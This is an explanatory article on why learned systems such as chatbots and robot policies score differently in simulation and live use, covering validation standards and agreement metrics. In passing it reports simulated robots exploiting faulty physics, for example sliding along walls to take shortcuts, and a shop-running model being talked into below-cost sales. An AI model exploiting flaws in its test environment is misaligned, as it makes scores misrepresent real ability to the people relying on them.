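# Why learned systems behave differently in simulation and in live use

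## What counts as a difference between simulated and live behaviour?

Learned systems, such as robot controllers, driving software, chatbots and some trading programs, are programs whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers usually test such a system before release in a simulation, where a physics engine, a file of old data or an imitated customer replaces the real surroundings. Scores often change once the system goes live. Roboticists call this the reality gap or the sim-to-real gap, and people who build products on language models have borrowed the term.

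The food-delivery company DoorDash has a support chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. The company used to test changes by releasing them to a small share of customers, often 1%, and reading the transcripts. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes the simulation that replaced this method. A second language model plays the customer, and stand-in software responds when the chatbot looks up an order or issues a refund. To check the simulation, the company ran the chatbot's order-status feature both in simulation and in live use. The simulation produced 302 conversations in five minutes, and 46% were escalated to human staff. Live use produced 175 conversations in seven hours, and 44% were escalated.

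The figures support a narrower claim than Gong and Bamba's conclusion that the simulated conversations were representative of real ones. With samples this small, chance could shift the difference in escalation rates by about nine points in either direction. Similar rates also do not establish that the same kinds of complaint led to escalation.

### The parts of a test

The DoorDash case contains the five parts that any test of this sort has. One is the system under test, which is the learned model together with the code, tools and settings through which it acts. A second DoorDash product shows why the system includes more than the model. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) reports that test scores dropped sharply when the company put a different language model into its shopping assistant. The new model formatted some tool inputs differently, and sometimes sent a structured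 object where a search tool expected plain text. Small repairs to the surrounding code and instructions restored the scores without changing the model.

The simulator is whatever replaces the live surroundings. At DoorDash, it consists of the stand-in order and refund software and the imitated customer. The inputs are the situations the system meets, which DoorDash extracts from old support transcripts. Then there are the people or things that respond to the system, such as customers for a chatbot, other drivers for a car, or other traders for a trading program. The measure of success is the rule that turns a run into a score. At DoorDash, another language model marks each conversation pass or fail against written criteria.

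Responders matter because most of these systems act more than once. A test is closed-loop if the system's actions change what it sees next, and open-loop otherwise. Replaying the customer's half of an old transcript would be open-loop, and the conversation would soon stop making sense because the recorded customer would be answering questions the new chatbot never asked.

Each part can be real or simulated independently of the others, so "simulation" and "live use" are the two ends of a range. Anthropic's *Project Vend* falls between them. The AI evaluation company Andon Labs had built a test in which language models ran a simulated vending business. In 2025, it and Anthropic let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The customers were real employees, who talked the model into discounts and started a craze for tungsten cubes, which the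 model sold below cost. But Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, and the model's email tool could not send real email.

The way success is measured can create a difference by itself. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a result from a simulated smart home in which waiting three seconds longer before grading raised one system's success rate at switching lights from 44% to 62%. If simulated and live tests are graded at different moments, their results can differ even though the system does exactly the same thing in both. Xu and colleagues guard against this kind of error by applying the same criteria and judge to simulated and live sessions.

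### One run is one draw

DoorDash's older support software was a decision tree, so an engineer who changed one node could trace the branch to see the effect. Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* that engineers lost this ability with language models, because the same message can get different replies.

A learned model is a function from an input *x* to a probability distribution over outputs, written *p*(*y* | *x*). The running service picks an output *y* from that distribution. A model that always gives the same answer assigns that output probability 1. Suppose a chatbot handles a certain refund request correctly with probability 0.8. A single run yields only a success or a failure, so the tester needs repeated runs to estimate that probability. Xu and colleagues therefore run each of 50 scenarios eight times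 in a full test of the shopping assistant, for 400 conversations in total.

In robotics, a policy is the function that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. A rollout is one complete run of a policy. A prompt is the text a language model receives, including any standing instructions from the developer. An agent is a system in which a model acts over repeated steps, usually by calling tools such as a search engine or a refund service. A backtest is a simulation that runs a trading program on past market data.

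### Defining the gap

Give every run a score, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected score is the long-run average over many runs, with the inputs, the responders and the model's outputs all varying as they do in that setting. The simulation–live gap is then:

gap = expected live score − expected simulated score

A negative gap means the system does worse live than the simulation suggested. DoorDash estimated a gap of −2 points for its escalation rate, though a lower escalation rate may be better.

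*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2026 survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, distinguishes the "reality gap" from the "performance gap". The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments in how objects move and what sensors register. The performance gap is the difference in a policy's expected score between the two environments. A poor simulator can still yield a small performance gap if the policy tolerates the errors, so Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues consider an exact copy of the world unnecessary as well as impossible. They define the performance gap as an absolute value, but keeping the sign is more useful here because a policy can score higher or lower in live use than in simulation.

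Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, reconstructed a robot's workspace from a short video and ran the same policies in the reconstruction and on the real arm. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points higher on the real arm, a difference of one or two trials out of the 15 run for each policy and task. In customer service, simulations have tended to overestimate success instead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with language models playing the customer.

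A small average gap can also hide large errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 τ-bench tasks into six equal groups by how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% in simulation, and it was 45.2% with participants in the United States, about 5 points lower. But on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, and on the tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Part of this discrepancy comes from sorting the tasks on only five runs each. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and will then tend to do better on a retest.

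The simulated score also depends on which language model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only that model, success on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Levels, rankings and verdicts

Whether a gap matters depends on what someone wants to do with the simulation. Take three customer-service agents with these invented scores:

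| Agent (invented) | Simulated success | Live success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 68% | −22 points |
| B | 81% | 55% | −26 points |
| C | 74% | 41% | −33 points |

Ranking agreement is perfect because simulation puts the systems in the same order as live use. Level agreement, which measures how close the two scores are, is very poor. A company can therefore rely on this simulator if it only wants to pick the best of the three, but not if it has promised to release nothing below 75%, because it would release A and B, which both score below that in live use.

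Robotics researchers often accept a simulation that ranks policies in the right order, even if its success rates are wrong. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a benchmark of simulated scenes, scores each scene on whether the better of two policies in simulation is also better on the real robot, and makes no claim about matching success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) considers both rankings and success rates but gives more weight to rankings and to whether the same disturbances cause problems in both settings. The reconstruction that Sato and colleagues built meets the ranking standard. It put three policies in the right order on both tasks, with high correlation measures, although it underestimated their success rates. Judging by rank is reasonable for research, where the usual question is which method works better, but release decisions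 depend on the success rates themselves.

A narrower question is whether a system that passed a particular scenario in simulation will also pass it live. Answering it requires paired trials, which run the same scenario both ways. Zhan and colleagues define two quantities for these trials. Verdict fidelity is the probability that the simulated and live verdicts on a scenario agree. False clearance risk is the probability of a live failure given a simulated pass. In their smart-home tests, all 240 trials with lights passed in simulation, but a camera in the room recorded 42 brief failures. Many details affect such figures, including when the result is checked. In one set of five trials, the agent switched a lamp off and checked it a tenth of a second later. All five passed in simulation, but the camera showed the lamp still lit each time. Once the lamp had time to settle, every trial passed.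 Zhan and colleagues therefore treat each figure as valid only for the scenarios, timing and equipment that produced it.

Two ways of grading can produce similar overall success rates while disagreeing about many individual conversations. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded and compared the answers with τ-bench's automatic grading. Participants counted 70.6% of the automatically graded failures as successes, and 33% of the passes as failures or only partial successes. If the 63.6% automatic pass rate applies to the same conversations, the two ways of grading disagree on nearly half of them, although their overall success rates differ by only about five percentage points.

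Chance also limits how often simulated and live verdicts agree. Suppose the simulator is flawless and an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 in both settings. One simulated run and one live run will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a fifth of the simulated passes will fail live. A tester who ran each scenario once would blame the simulator for these disagreements. Repeating each scenario and comparing success rates avoids this mistake.

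### Splitting the gap into parts

To find out what caused agent A's fall from 90% to 68%, a developer can replace the simulated parts one at a time and rerun the test after each change. The following figures are again invented.

In full simulation the agent scores 90%. The score falls to 88% when the developer moves the agent onto the live serving stack (the hardware, numerical routines, settings and routing that turn a trained model into a running service). It then falls to 80% when live inputs replace the test scenarios, to 71% when real users replace imitated ones, and to 68% when grading is also live, for example done by customers. The steps of −2, −8, −9 and −3 points must add up to the whole gap of −22, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, leaving 68 − 90.

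It would be natural to conclude that real users cost the agent nine points. But suppose the developer had brought in real users first, while the requests were still the tidy ones from the test set. An impatient or vague customer does less harm when the request is routine, so the score might fall only from 90% to 84%. Live inputs might then take it to 73%, the serving stack to 71% and live grading to 68%. The total is the same and the shares are different:

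| Part replaced (invented figures) | Serving stack first | Users first | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving stack | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Inputs | −8 | −11 | −9.5 |
| Users | −9 | −6 | −7.5 |
| Grading | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Whole gap | −22 | −22 | −22 |

The shares change with the order of replacement, and no order is the correct one. They change because inputs and users interact. Together they lower performance by three points more than the sum of their separate effects.

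The last column shows Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages a part's contribution over every possible order. The averages here assume that only inputs and users interact. Zhang, Singh and colleagues use Shapley values in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) to explain why a model's performance changes between two sets of data. They work out how the model would perform if only some features of the data had shifted, repeat this for every combination, and divide the total change accordingly. Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so four parts make 16. Zhang and colleagues avoid running them all by reweighting data they already have. This requires knowing which variables influence which, and it cannot cover kinds of input absent from the original data.

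Averaging divides the difference fairly, but a developer may need a different number. One who is deciding whether to make simulated customers more realistic needs to know how much the score changes when only the customers change. In the invented example, a perfect imitation would lower the simulated score from 90% to 84%, still 16 points above the live score.

Zhou and colleagues measured a real step of this kind by changing only the customers and keeping the agent, the tasks and the automatic grading fixed. Their participants were recruits acting out written tasks, so the inputs were still those of the test, and the step corresponds to the "users first" column. The effect could be larger or smaller with real users who also bring their own problems. There is also a measured breakdown of prediction error for the language model GPT-5.4, but it divides the error differently.

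## What makes a simulation credible, and how is that checked?

Calculating the gap between simulated and live performance requires a live score. Developers want to rely on a simulation before they have one, so they need another reason to believe its results. Engineers who simulate factories, aircraft and medical devices faced this problem long before learned systems were common, and the field of simulation validation grew out of their answers.

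Simulation research uses three terms that are easy to confuse. Verification means checking that a simulator's program does what its designers intended. Validity means that the simulator is accurate enough for a stated purpose. Credibility means that decision-makers are justifiably willing to rely on the results for that purpose. The field took a while to distinguish these terms. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) describes a much-cited 1967 article that had "verification" in its title but discussed methods of validation.

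### From the real system to a program

Robert Sargent, an engineer at Syracuse University, published a diagram in 1981 that the field still uses. *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2005) calls its three elements the problem entity, the conceptual model and the computerized model. The problem entity is the real system. The conceptual model describes that system in words, logic or equations for a particular study. The computerized model is the program that implements the description. Analysis of the real system produces the description, programming turns the description into the program, and experiments on the program lead to conclusions about the real system.

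A simulator for a support chatbot, like DoorDash's but with invented details, can illustrate the four checks that go with these steps. Suppose the designers decide that each simulated customer has one problem, knows the order number and gives up after ten messages.

- **Conceptual validation** asks whether these assumptions are reasonable for the purpose. If real customers often bring two problems at once, the simulator fails here, before anyone has written any code.
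- **Verification** compares the program with the description. If the stand-in refund software should refuse claims after 30 days and actually refuses them after 13, the design is sound and the program is wrong.
- **Operational validation** compares the simulator's output with the real system's. DoorDash's comparison of simulated and live escalation rates is a check of this kind.
- **Data validity** concerns the data that go into building the simulator, testing it and running experiments on it. Old transcripts that leave out everyone who hung up early would fail.

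Operational validation gets the most attention because it compares results directly, but a mismatch does not show what caused it. Sargent and Balci describe an unusual case from the early 1970s in which a doctoral student of Sargent's, who was simulating an experimental computer at IBM, compared the simulation with the machine and found a programming error in the machine's operating system.

Several of Sargent's techniques need no live data. An extreme-condition test sets an input to an unlikely value and checks that the output makes sense. For example, a factory with no parts in process should normally produce nothing. Sensitivity analysis varies an uncertain input to see whether the results change much. In *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, Law (2022) gives the example of a probability that experts put at 0.75. The analyst also runs the model at 0.70 and 0.80, and if the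 results barely change, the estimate doesn't need refining. Law warns against varying one factor at a time when several are uncertain, because factors interact, as inputs and users did in the invented breakdown of agent A's score.

This scheme is hard to apply to a language model that plays the customer. Experts can inspect the prompt its designers write, but most of the imitated customer's behaviour comes from training, and there is no written list of assumptions behind it. Conceptual validation can therefore check little, and the simulation's credibility depends mostly on operational validation.

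### Valid for what, and where

Sargent counts a model as valid for a set of conditions if its error under those conditions is within the range that its purpose allows. The same model may be invalid under other conditions. The developers should set the allowed error before they build the model, or very early on, because they may later be tempted to accept whatever error they get. Many successful tests do not establish that a model is valid throughout its intended range of use, and a single failure within that range makes it invalid for the range.

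Law describes how the US Air Force applied this to a simulation of a bomber wing. The Air Force wanted to know how new logistics policies would affect availability, the share of time in which the bombers could fly. Analysts first simulated nine months that had already happened, under the existing policy. The model gave an availability of 0.873, and the records showed 0.9. The Air Force accepted the error because 0.873 would still have provided enough bombers for its missions. If the missions had required 0.88, the same error would have made the model wrongly predict a shortage.

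The comparison covered only the old policy, and the Air Force wanted to know about new ones. Law concedes that there is no definitive way to validate a model of a system that hasn't been built, and that confidence depends on how much the old and new systems have in common. Developers of learned systems are nearly always in this position, because they check the simulator against the version in service and then use it to judge the next version, which may fail in ways the old one did not.

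Law uses "credible" more loosely than the definition above, for any model that the decision-maker accepts as correct, with or without good reason. Decision-makers may reject a valid model because they do not understand its assumptions or disagree with them, and they may accept an invalid one because it has a good animation. At a candy-packaging plant, a new operations manager who knew nothing about the model saw the animation and declared, "That's my system!" Accuracy can also make a model credible. At a paper-pulp plant, a model reproduced the throughput of two machines to within about 1%, which led a vice-president to trust its finding that the plant did not need a third.

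A blind comparison makes better use of people's impressions. Experts look at real and simulated records without knowing which are which, and if they can tell them apart, their reasons show the developers what to fix. Who decides whether the model is valid also matters. Sargent notes that the developers often do this themselves, and generally prefers to involve the users or, for large projects, an independent party.

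### Two ways to reach the wrong verdict

Around 1980, Balci and Sargent treated validation as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the model is valid. The tester may reject a valid model, which is the model builder's risk because the builder loses good work, or accept an invalid one, which is the model user's risk because the user then makes decisions with it.

An invented example shows how the two trade off. A company calls a simulator adequate if its success rate is 2 percentage points away from the live rate, and inadequate if it is 10 points away. The company cannot know the true gap exactly, so it runs equal numbers of simulated and live trials, with success rates near 50%, and accepts the simulator if the measured gap is below some limit.

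| Limit on the measured gap | Trials in each setting | Builder's risk | User's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 200 | 36% | 16% |
| 8 points | 200 | 14% | 34% |
| 5 points | 800 | 12% | 2% |

Allowing a larger mismatch between simulated and live results lowers the builder's risk of having a good simulator rejected, but raises the user's risk of relying on a bad one. Only more data reduces both risks, and live trials are usually the most expensive part of collecting it. Where a failure could injure someone, the user's risk should be kept small, even if that means rejecting some good simulators.

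Law doubts that formal tests suit this job. The usual ones assume that observations are independent and that conditions stay the same, but real systems rarely meet these assumptions. When a factory is busy, all the parts in it wait longer, and a restaurant's computer failure would send a support chatbot many similar complaints at once.

His other, more fundamental doubt is that a test of whether the model and the system are the same will reject any model, given enough data, because every model is an approximation. For example, in samples as small as DoorDash's, a two-point difference in escalation rates could easily be chance. With 10,000 conversations in each setting and the same two rates, the simulation would fail a standard test of whether it matches live use, though it would be no worse than before.

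Law prefers to ask whether the difference is large enough to change a conclusion. A confidence interval, the range of gaps compatible with the data, is more useful for this than a verdict of "same" or "different", though it also needs adjusting when observations are not independent. For DoorDash, the interval runs from about −11 to +7 points. A company that can tolerate an error of 12 points could conclude that the simulation is close enough, but one that can tolerate only 5 would need more conversations.

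### How standards set the amount of evidence

Someone still has to decide how much checking is enough. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations*, first issued in 2008 and last revised in 2024, was written partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A block of foam had struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and the accident board found that engineers had assessed the damage with a model calibrated on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller.

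The standard starts by grading the model's influence on a decision from 1, where there is ample evidence from the real system, to 5, where the model is the only evidence. It also grades the consequence of a wrong decision from negligible to catastrophic. A grid combines the two grades. A model falls in the red zone, where the whole standard should apply, if it is the sole basis for a decision with moderate consequences or has moderate influence on a decision that could kill someone if wrong. A model with negligible influence on that second decision falls in the yellow zone, where managers and the agency's technical authority decide how much of the standard to follow.

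NASA then grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on separate factors. For validation, level 1 requires only a sound conceptual model. Level 2 requires the simulation to agree with a similar system on at least some important outputs. Level 3 requires agreement with the real system on all important outputs, in a representative environment. Level 4 requires agreement on every output, in the real operating environment and across the full range of operation. On its own, DoorDash's comparison of escalation rates would reach level 2 at most because, although the data came from real customers, they covered only one feature and one output.

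The standard warns against combining the grades into one score. Sargent objects to scoring models for similar reasons: a model can pass overall and still have a defect that needs fixing, and a score makes subjective judgements look objective.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adapted several of NASA's ideas for medical devices in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40, 2018), which is still the current edition. Its central rule is that the evidence for a model should be proportionate to the risk of relying on it, where risk again combines the model's influence with the harm of a wrong decision. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies V&V 40 to part of a knee implant. FDA (2024), the US medical regulator, describes its 2023 guidance on simulation as building on this approach.

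Driving regulators use a similar list. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers submit simulation results as evidence if they can show that their simulation tools are credible. It names five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can do and what risks come with using them;
- accuracy, or how well they reproduce real data;
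- correctness, or how sound their data and algorithms are;
- usability, or what training and experience their operators need;
- fitness for purpose, or how well they suit the vehicle and the conditions it will drive in.

The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving systems use the same five properties. Correctness corresponds roughly to Sargent's verification and data validity, and accuracy to operational validation. Usability isn't in Sargent's diagram, but it is a sensible addition because an untrained user can get a misleading result even from a good simulator.

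### A worked case

*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) discusses how V&V 40 would apply to devices that adjust a patient's treatment automatically. One such device gives fluid to people who have lost blood and changes the rate as their blood pressure changes. Developers can test its controller on a simulated patient, a set of equations that predicts blood pressure from the fluid given. The example below follows the paper's outline, with invented numbers.

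The process begins with the question of interest, which in this case is whether the controller will keep average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg in adults who have lost up to 40% of their blood. The next step is to specify the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute. Here the company will run the controller on 1,000 simulated patients and use the results alone to decide who may join the first clinical study.

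The model's influence is therefore as high as it can be, and a wrong answer could kill a patient. If the company also ran thorough animal studies, the model's influence would fall and so would the demands on it, although the possible harm would stay the same.

Because the risk is high, the company should set strict goals before it collects the data. It decides to tolerate errors of up to 5 mmHg in the simulated pressure, so it requires every simulated patient to stay above 70 mmHg rather than 65. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposes a similar rule for blood flowing through a medical device, where the acceptable error depends on how close the predicted stress is to the level that damages red blood cells.

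To verify the model, the company first checks the code against problems with known answers, then halves the simulation's time step and confirms that the pressures hardly change. It then validates the model against records of earlier patients that it had set aside, because validation needs measurements that weren't used to tune the model. The simulated pressures are all within 4 mmHg of the measured ones, which meets the goal set for the model.

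The last step is to check applicability, which means whether that evidence bears on the question. The argument for the model fails here because none of the earlier patients had lost more than 30% of their blood, and the company wants to treat people who have lost 40%. The body's response may change between those two levels. The company can find more data, limit the study to patients with smaller losses, or add animal studies so that less depends on the model. Adjusting the equations until the curves at 40% look plausible would add no evidence.

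Practice has often fallen well short of this. Parvinian and colleagues reviewed studies of such devices and found no clear link between what a simulated patient was for and how much evidence supported it. Developers modified older models and rarely checked whether the old evidence still applied. Some reported how well the model fitted data without making clear whether they had tuned it on the same data.

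A company can also use a model that passed every check and still go wrong if it misjudges its patients. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hip implant, where an analyst who misjudges how many steps a patient takes in a year may draw the wrong conclusions about how the bone around the implant will change.

Szabó argues more broadly in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that the ASME and NASA standards call for evidence that people carried out the right activities, which does not tell a decision-maker whether the predictions are reliable enough. This is partly unfair, because V&V 40 does call for an assessment of how closely the model agrees with experiment, and ties the required agreement to the context of use. But it leaves the user to set the number. In the worked case, the conclusion depends on whether 5 mmHg was the right tolerance, and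 no standard supplies that figure.

### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz rejected the terms "verification" and "validation" for models of natural systems, such as those that predict how groundwater moves. They argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate such models. Natural systems are open, meaning that outside influences act on them and nobody knows all the relevant conditions. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory, the measurements or a background assumption.

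Agreement with observation only partially confirms a model, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel each other. Calling a model "validated" therefore suggests more certainty than the agreement justifies.

Simulation engineers mostly accept that no model is absolutely valid. Law writes that absolute validity does not exist and is not even desirable, since the point of a model is to simplify. On this view, validating a model means showing only that it is adequate for a particular purpose. The Air Force, for example, needed to know only that an error of about three points in its model would not leave it short of aircraft.

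The reply answers the charge that validation pretends to establish truth. It answers the worry about cancelling errors less well, because a claim of adequacy also covers cases that nobody has checked yet, and two errors that cancel now may add up when conditions change. Customer service is an open system in this sense, because a new promotion or a payment failure can change what people write overnight. Law accepts that some cases are hopeless, such as a naval weapon in a future battle whose location and opponents nobody knows. The practical answer is to set a time limit on the verdict. Law says that analysts should re-examine a model's validity for each new application, partly because its assumptions may no longer hold.

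### Where a learned system strains the scheme

Any validation study tests a limited number of points and then relies on the model between and around them. Viceconti and colleagues spell out what justifies this for the physics-based models that V&V 40 covers. They split the difference between a measured outcome *O* and the model's prediction *Ô* into three parts:

*O* − *Ô* = data error + knowledge error + numerical error

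Data error comes from imprecise measurements and averages out over many experiments if the measurements are unbiased. Verification shows that numerical error is small. The remaining error is knowledge error, which arises because the theory does not fully match reality, and validation estimates its size.

To use that estimate elsewhere, the analyst has to assume that knowledge error stays small and nearly constant over a wide range of inputs and then grows smoothly. This is usually reasonable in mechanics. For example, a model that treats metal as perfectly springy works well until the metal starts to deform permanently, and then gets steadily worse. Engineers know roughly where that point is before they run any tests.

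There is no comparable theory for predicting where a learned model will start to go wrong. Viceconti and colleagues conclude that such models are never truly validated and that only continued testing can support them. Choosing a network's structure is itself an assumption about the world, so they go too far in writing that learned models have no knowledge error because they do not, in general, rely on prior knowledge. The handbook that accompanies NASA's standard, NASA (2026), warns that a network can be too simple to match the real system, or so complex that it learns coincidental patterns. It also warns that training data can be "too clean", leaving the model unable to handle noisy real inputs.

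The discussion so far concerns learned models inside the simulator, such as an imitated customer. A learned system under test creates a further difficulty, even if the simulator is an ordinary physics engine. Suppose the simulator misplaces an object by *d* millimetres, and moving the object by one millimetre never changes the system's expected score by more than *L* points. Then this error can add at most *L* × *d* points to the simulation–live gap. With *L* = 2, a 3 mm error adds at most 6 points.

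For a simple controller, an engineer can often work out *L*. For a large neural network, the limits an engineer can calculate for *L* are usually too loose to be useful, and the network may react sharply to a shadow or texture that the designers left out of the simulation as unimportant. For a chatbot, even the way to measure the distance between a simulated customer's message and a real one is unclear. These difficulties are one reason Zhan and colleagues limit their smart-home figures to the scenarios they tested. Underspecification, where models with equal test scores behave differently on new inputs, makes the problem worse.

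*From the digital twins in healthcare to the Virtual Human Twin* (2023) reports that current standards treat a one-off assessment as possible for models built on scientific knowledge. Assessment of models built from data is still debated, but most opinion favours monitoring them throughout their use. As a rule of thumb for partly learned models, Viceconti and colleagues also suggest testing many points and never trusting a prediction outside the range tested. This rule is easy to apply to blood loss, where 40% is clearly outside a range tested only up to 30%, but nobody has a dependable way to tell whether a camera image or a customer's message falls within the tested range.

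## How closely do simulated results match real ones for robots and vehicles?

Nobody can calculate how a large neural network will react to small errors in a simulator, so roboticists measure the effect by running the same policy in simulation and on the real machine and comparing the scores. Most of these studies use robot arms that move objects on a table. In the best recent ones, simulation ranks policies in nearly the same order as real tests do, but individual success rates in simulation can still be tens of percentage points too high or too low.

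### Physical causes of the gap

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a held object can switch between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save time by modeling contact at single points with a simplified friction rule, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the robot. Simulated motors also tend to deliver the commanded force at once, whereas real motors lag, have some play in their gears, and can't produce as much force on a weak battery.

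Other errors affect the policy's inputs and their timing. Many simulators add sensor noise of a fixed size, but a real depth camera's readings get noisier with distance and have gaps at the edges of objects. Messages between a real robot's parts can arrive late or not at all. Rendered images may lack the lens flare, fine textures and uneven lighting found in real camera images.

These errors matter only if the policy reacts to them, and training in simulation can make that more likely. A policy may score well in simulation by learning a trick that works only because the simulated physics is wrong.

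### Two measures of agreement

The sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores. If policy *i* scores *xᵢ* on the robot and *yᵢ* in simulation, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²]

A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, but the two scores can still differ.

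Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking errors are. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that simulation and reality order differently, and takes the largest difference in real score among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these values over all *N* policies:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| × *vᵢⱼ*

Here *vᵢⱼ* is 1 if the two settings rank *i* and *j* differently, and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally well on the robot therefore adds only a small penalty.

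In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) present a system that uses a video to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular scene. They ran five policies 25 times each on the task of putting a banana and an apple on a plate.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 40% | 32% |
| DreamZero | 8% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4% | 20% |
| π0 | 0% | 4% |

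The simulated and real rankings of the five policies differ only in the order of DreamZero and GR00T N1.6, whose real scores are 0.04 apart, or one run in 25. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures ranking errors by taking the largest real-score gap between each policy and any policy it is misordered with, then averaging these gaps. The gap is 0.04 for each of the two swapped policies and 0 for the other three, so MMRV is 0.08 / 5 = 0.016. The correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.96.

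That correlation is high largely because the scores range so widely. It falls to 0.50 for the three weakest policies, so the simulator separates good policies from bad ones much better than it separates similar ones. Some researchers widen the range on purpose. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GSWorld*, trained policies with different amounts of data so that they could compare "good" and "bad" ones, and Sato and colleagues added a third type of policy for the same reason. This is a sensible way to check that a simulator responds to quality at all, but a developer choosing between two similar versions of a product needs a harder test.

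A high correlation can also depend on a single run. On another of the SimFoundry tasks, throwing away a cup, three policies succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real runs, and in 0%, 4% and 0% of simulated runs. The simulated scores include only one success in 75 runs, yet the correlation is 0.91. If that run had failed, all the simulated scores would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

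Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. For the three invented customer-service agents in the first section, the correlation is above 0.99 and the MMRV is 0, although simulation overestimates their success rates by 22 to 33 points.

### From navigation to robot arms

In a 2020 study of indoor navigation robots, Kadian and colleagues introduced a coefficient that measures the correlation between simulated and real performance. They found that simulated robots had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, taking shortcuts that a real robot could not. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, including the one that allowed sliding, its scores predicted real performance much better.

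SIMPLER, published in 2024, extended the idea to robot arms and introduced MMRV. It ran policies trained on real data in simulated scenes matched to real ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that matching backgrounds and textures took a lot of manual work, and that the result was hard to carry over to new conditions. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites a later comparison of five policies, with 1,115 real runs and three simulators, in which SIMPLER's rankings agreed only weakly with the real robot's. Much recent work therefore automates the matching, so that developers can build and check a simulator for each new set-up.

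### Right order, wrong success rates

The SimFoundry results show that simulated success rates can differ widely from real ones even when the measured ranking error is zero. On a task that involved stacking a bowl and a cup on a plate, the policies π0 and π0.5 both succeeded in every real run, but in simulation they succeeded in only 34% and 64% of runs. GR00T N1.6 scored 40% on the robot and 0% in simulation. MMRV for this task was still zero. Simulation did separate π0 and π0.5, which had tied on the robot, but MMRV multiplies that error by the difference between their real success rates, which was zero.

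Across all seven tasks, the average correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. On the four simpler tasks, where five existing policies ran without further training, real success averaged only about one point higher than simulated success. On the three harder tasks, for which Ranawaka and colleagues trained three of the policies on 50 real demonstrations per task, it averaged 36 points higher.

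The harder tasks have several steps, so small differences at each step compound. Suppose a policy completes each of four steps with probability 0.9 on the robot and 0.8 in simulation. It completes the whole task 66% of the time on the robot and 41% in simulation, so a 10-point gap at each step becomes a 25-point gap for the whole task.

Ranawaka and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by starting some simulated runs with the first steps already done, for example with the drawer open for the task of putting a marker away. The average correlation on the three hard tasks rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The success rates for storing the marker also became much closer, at 52% in simulation and 48% on the robot for π0. But the real robot still had to open the drawer, so the two figures are close because an easier simulated task happened to offset a simulator that was too hard. Oreskes and her co-authors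 warned about this kind of cancelling error.

Sato and colleagues' reconstruction mostly underestimated success by 7 to 14 points, but it gave even higher correlations, 0.98 and 0.99 on its two tasks, with an MMRV of zero on both. They ranked only three policies, all trained on real demonstrations. The one score the reconstruction did not underestimate came from a policy that did equally badly on the harder task in simulation and in reality.

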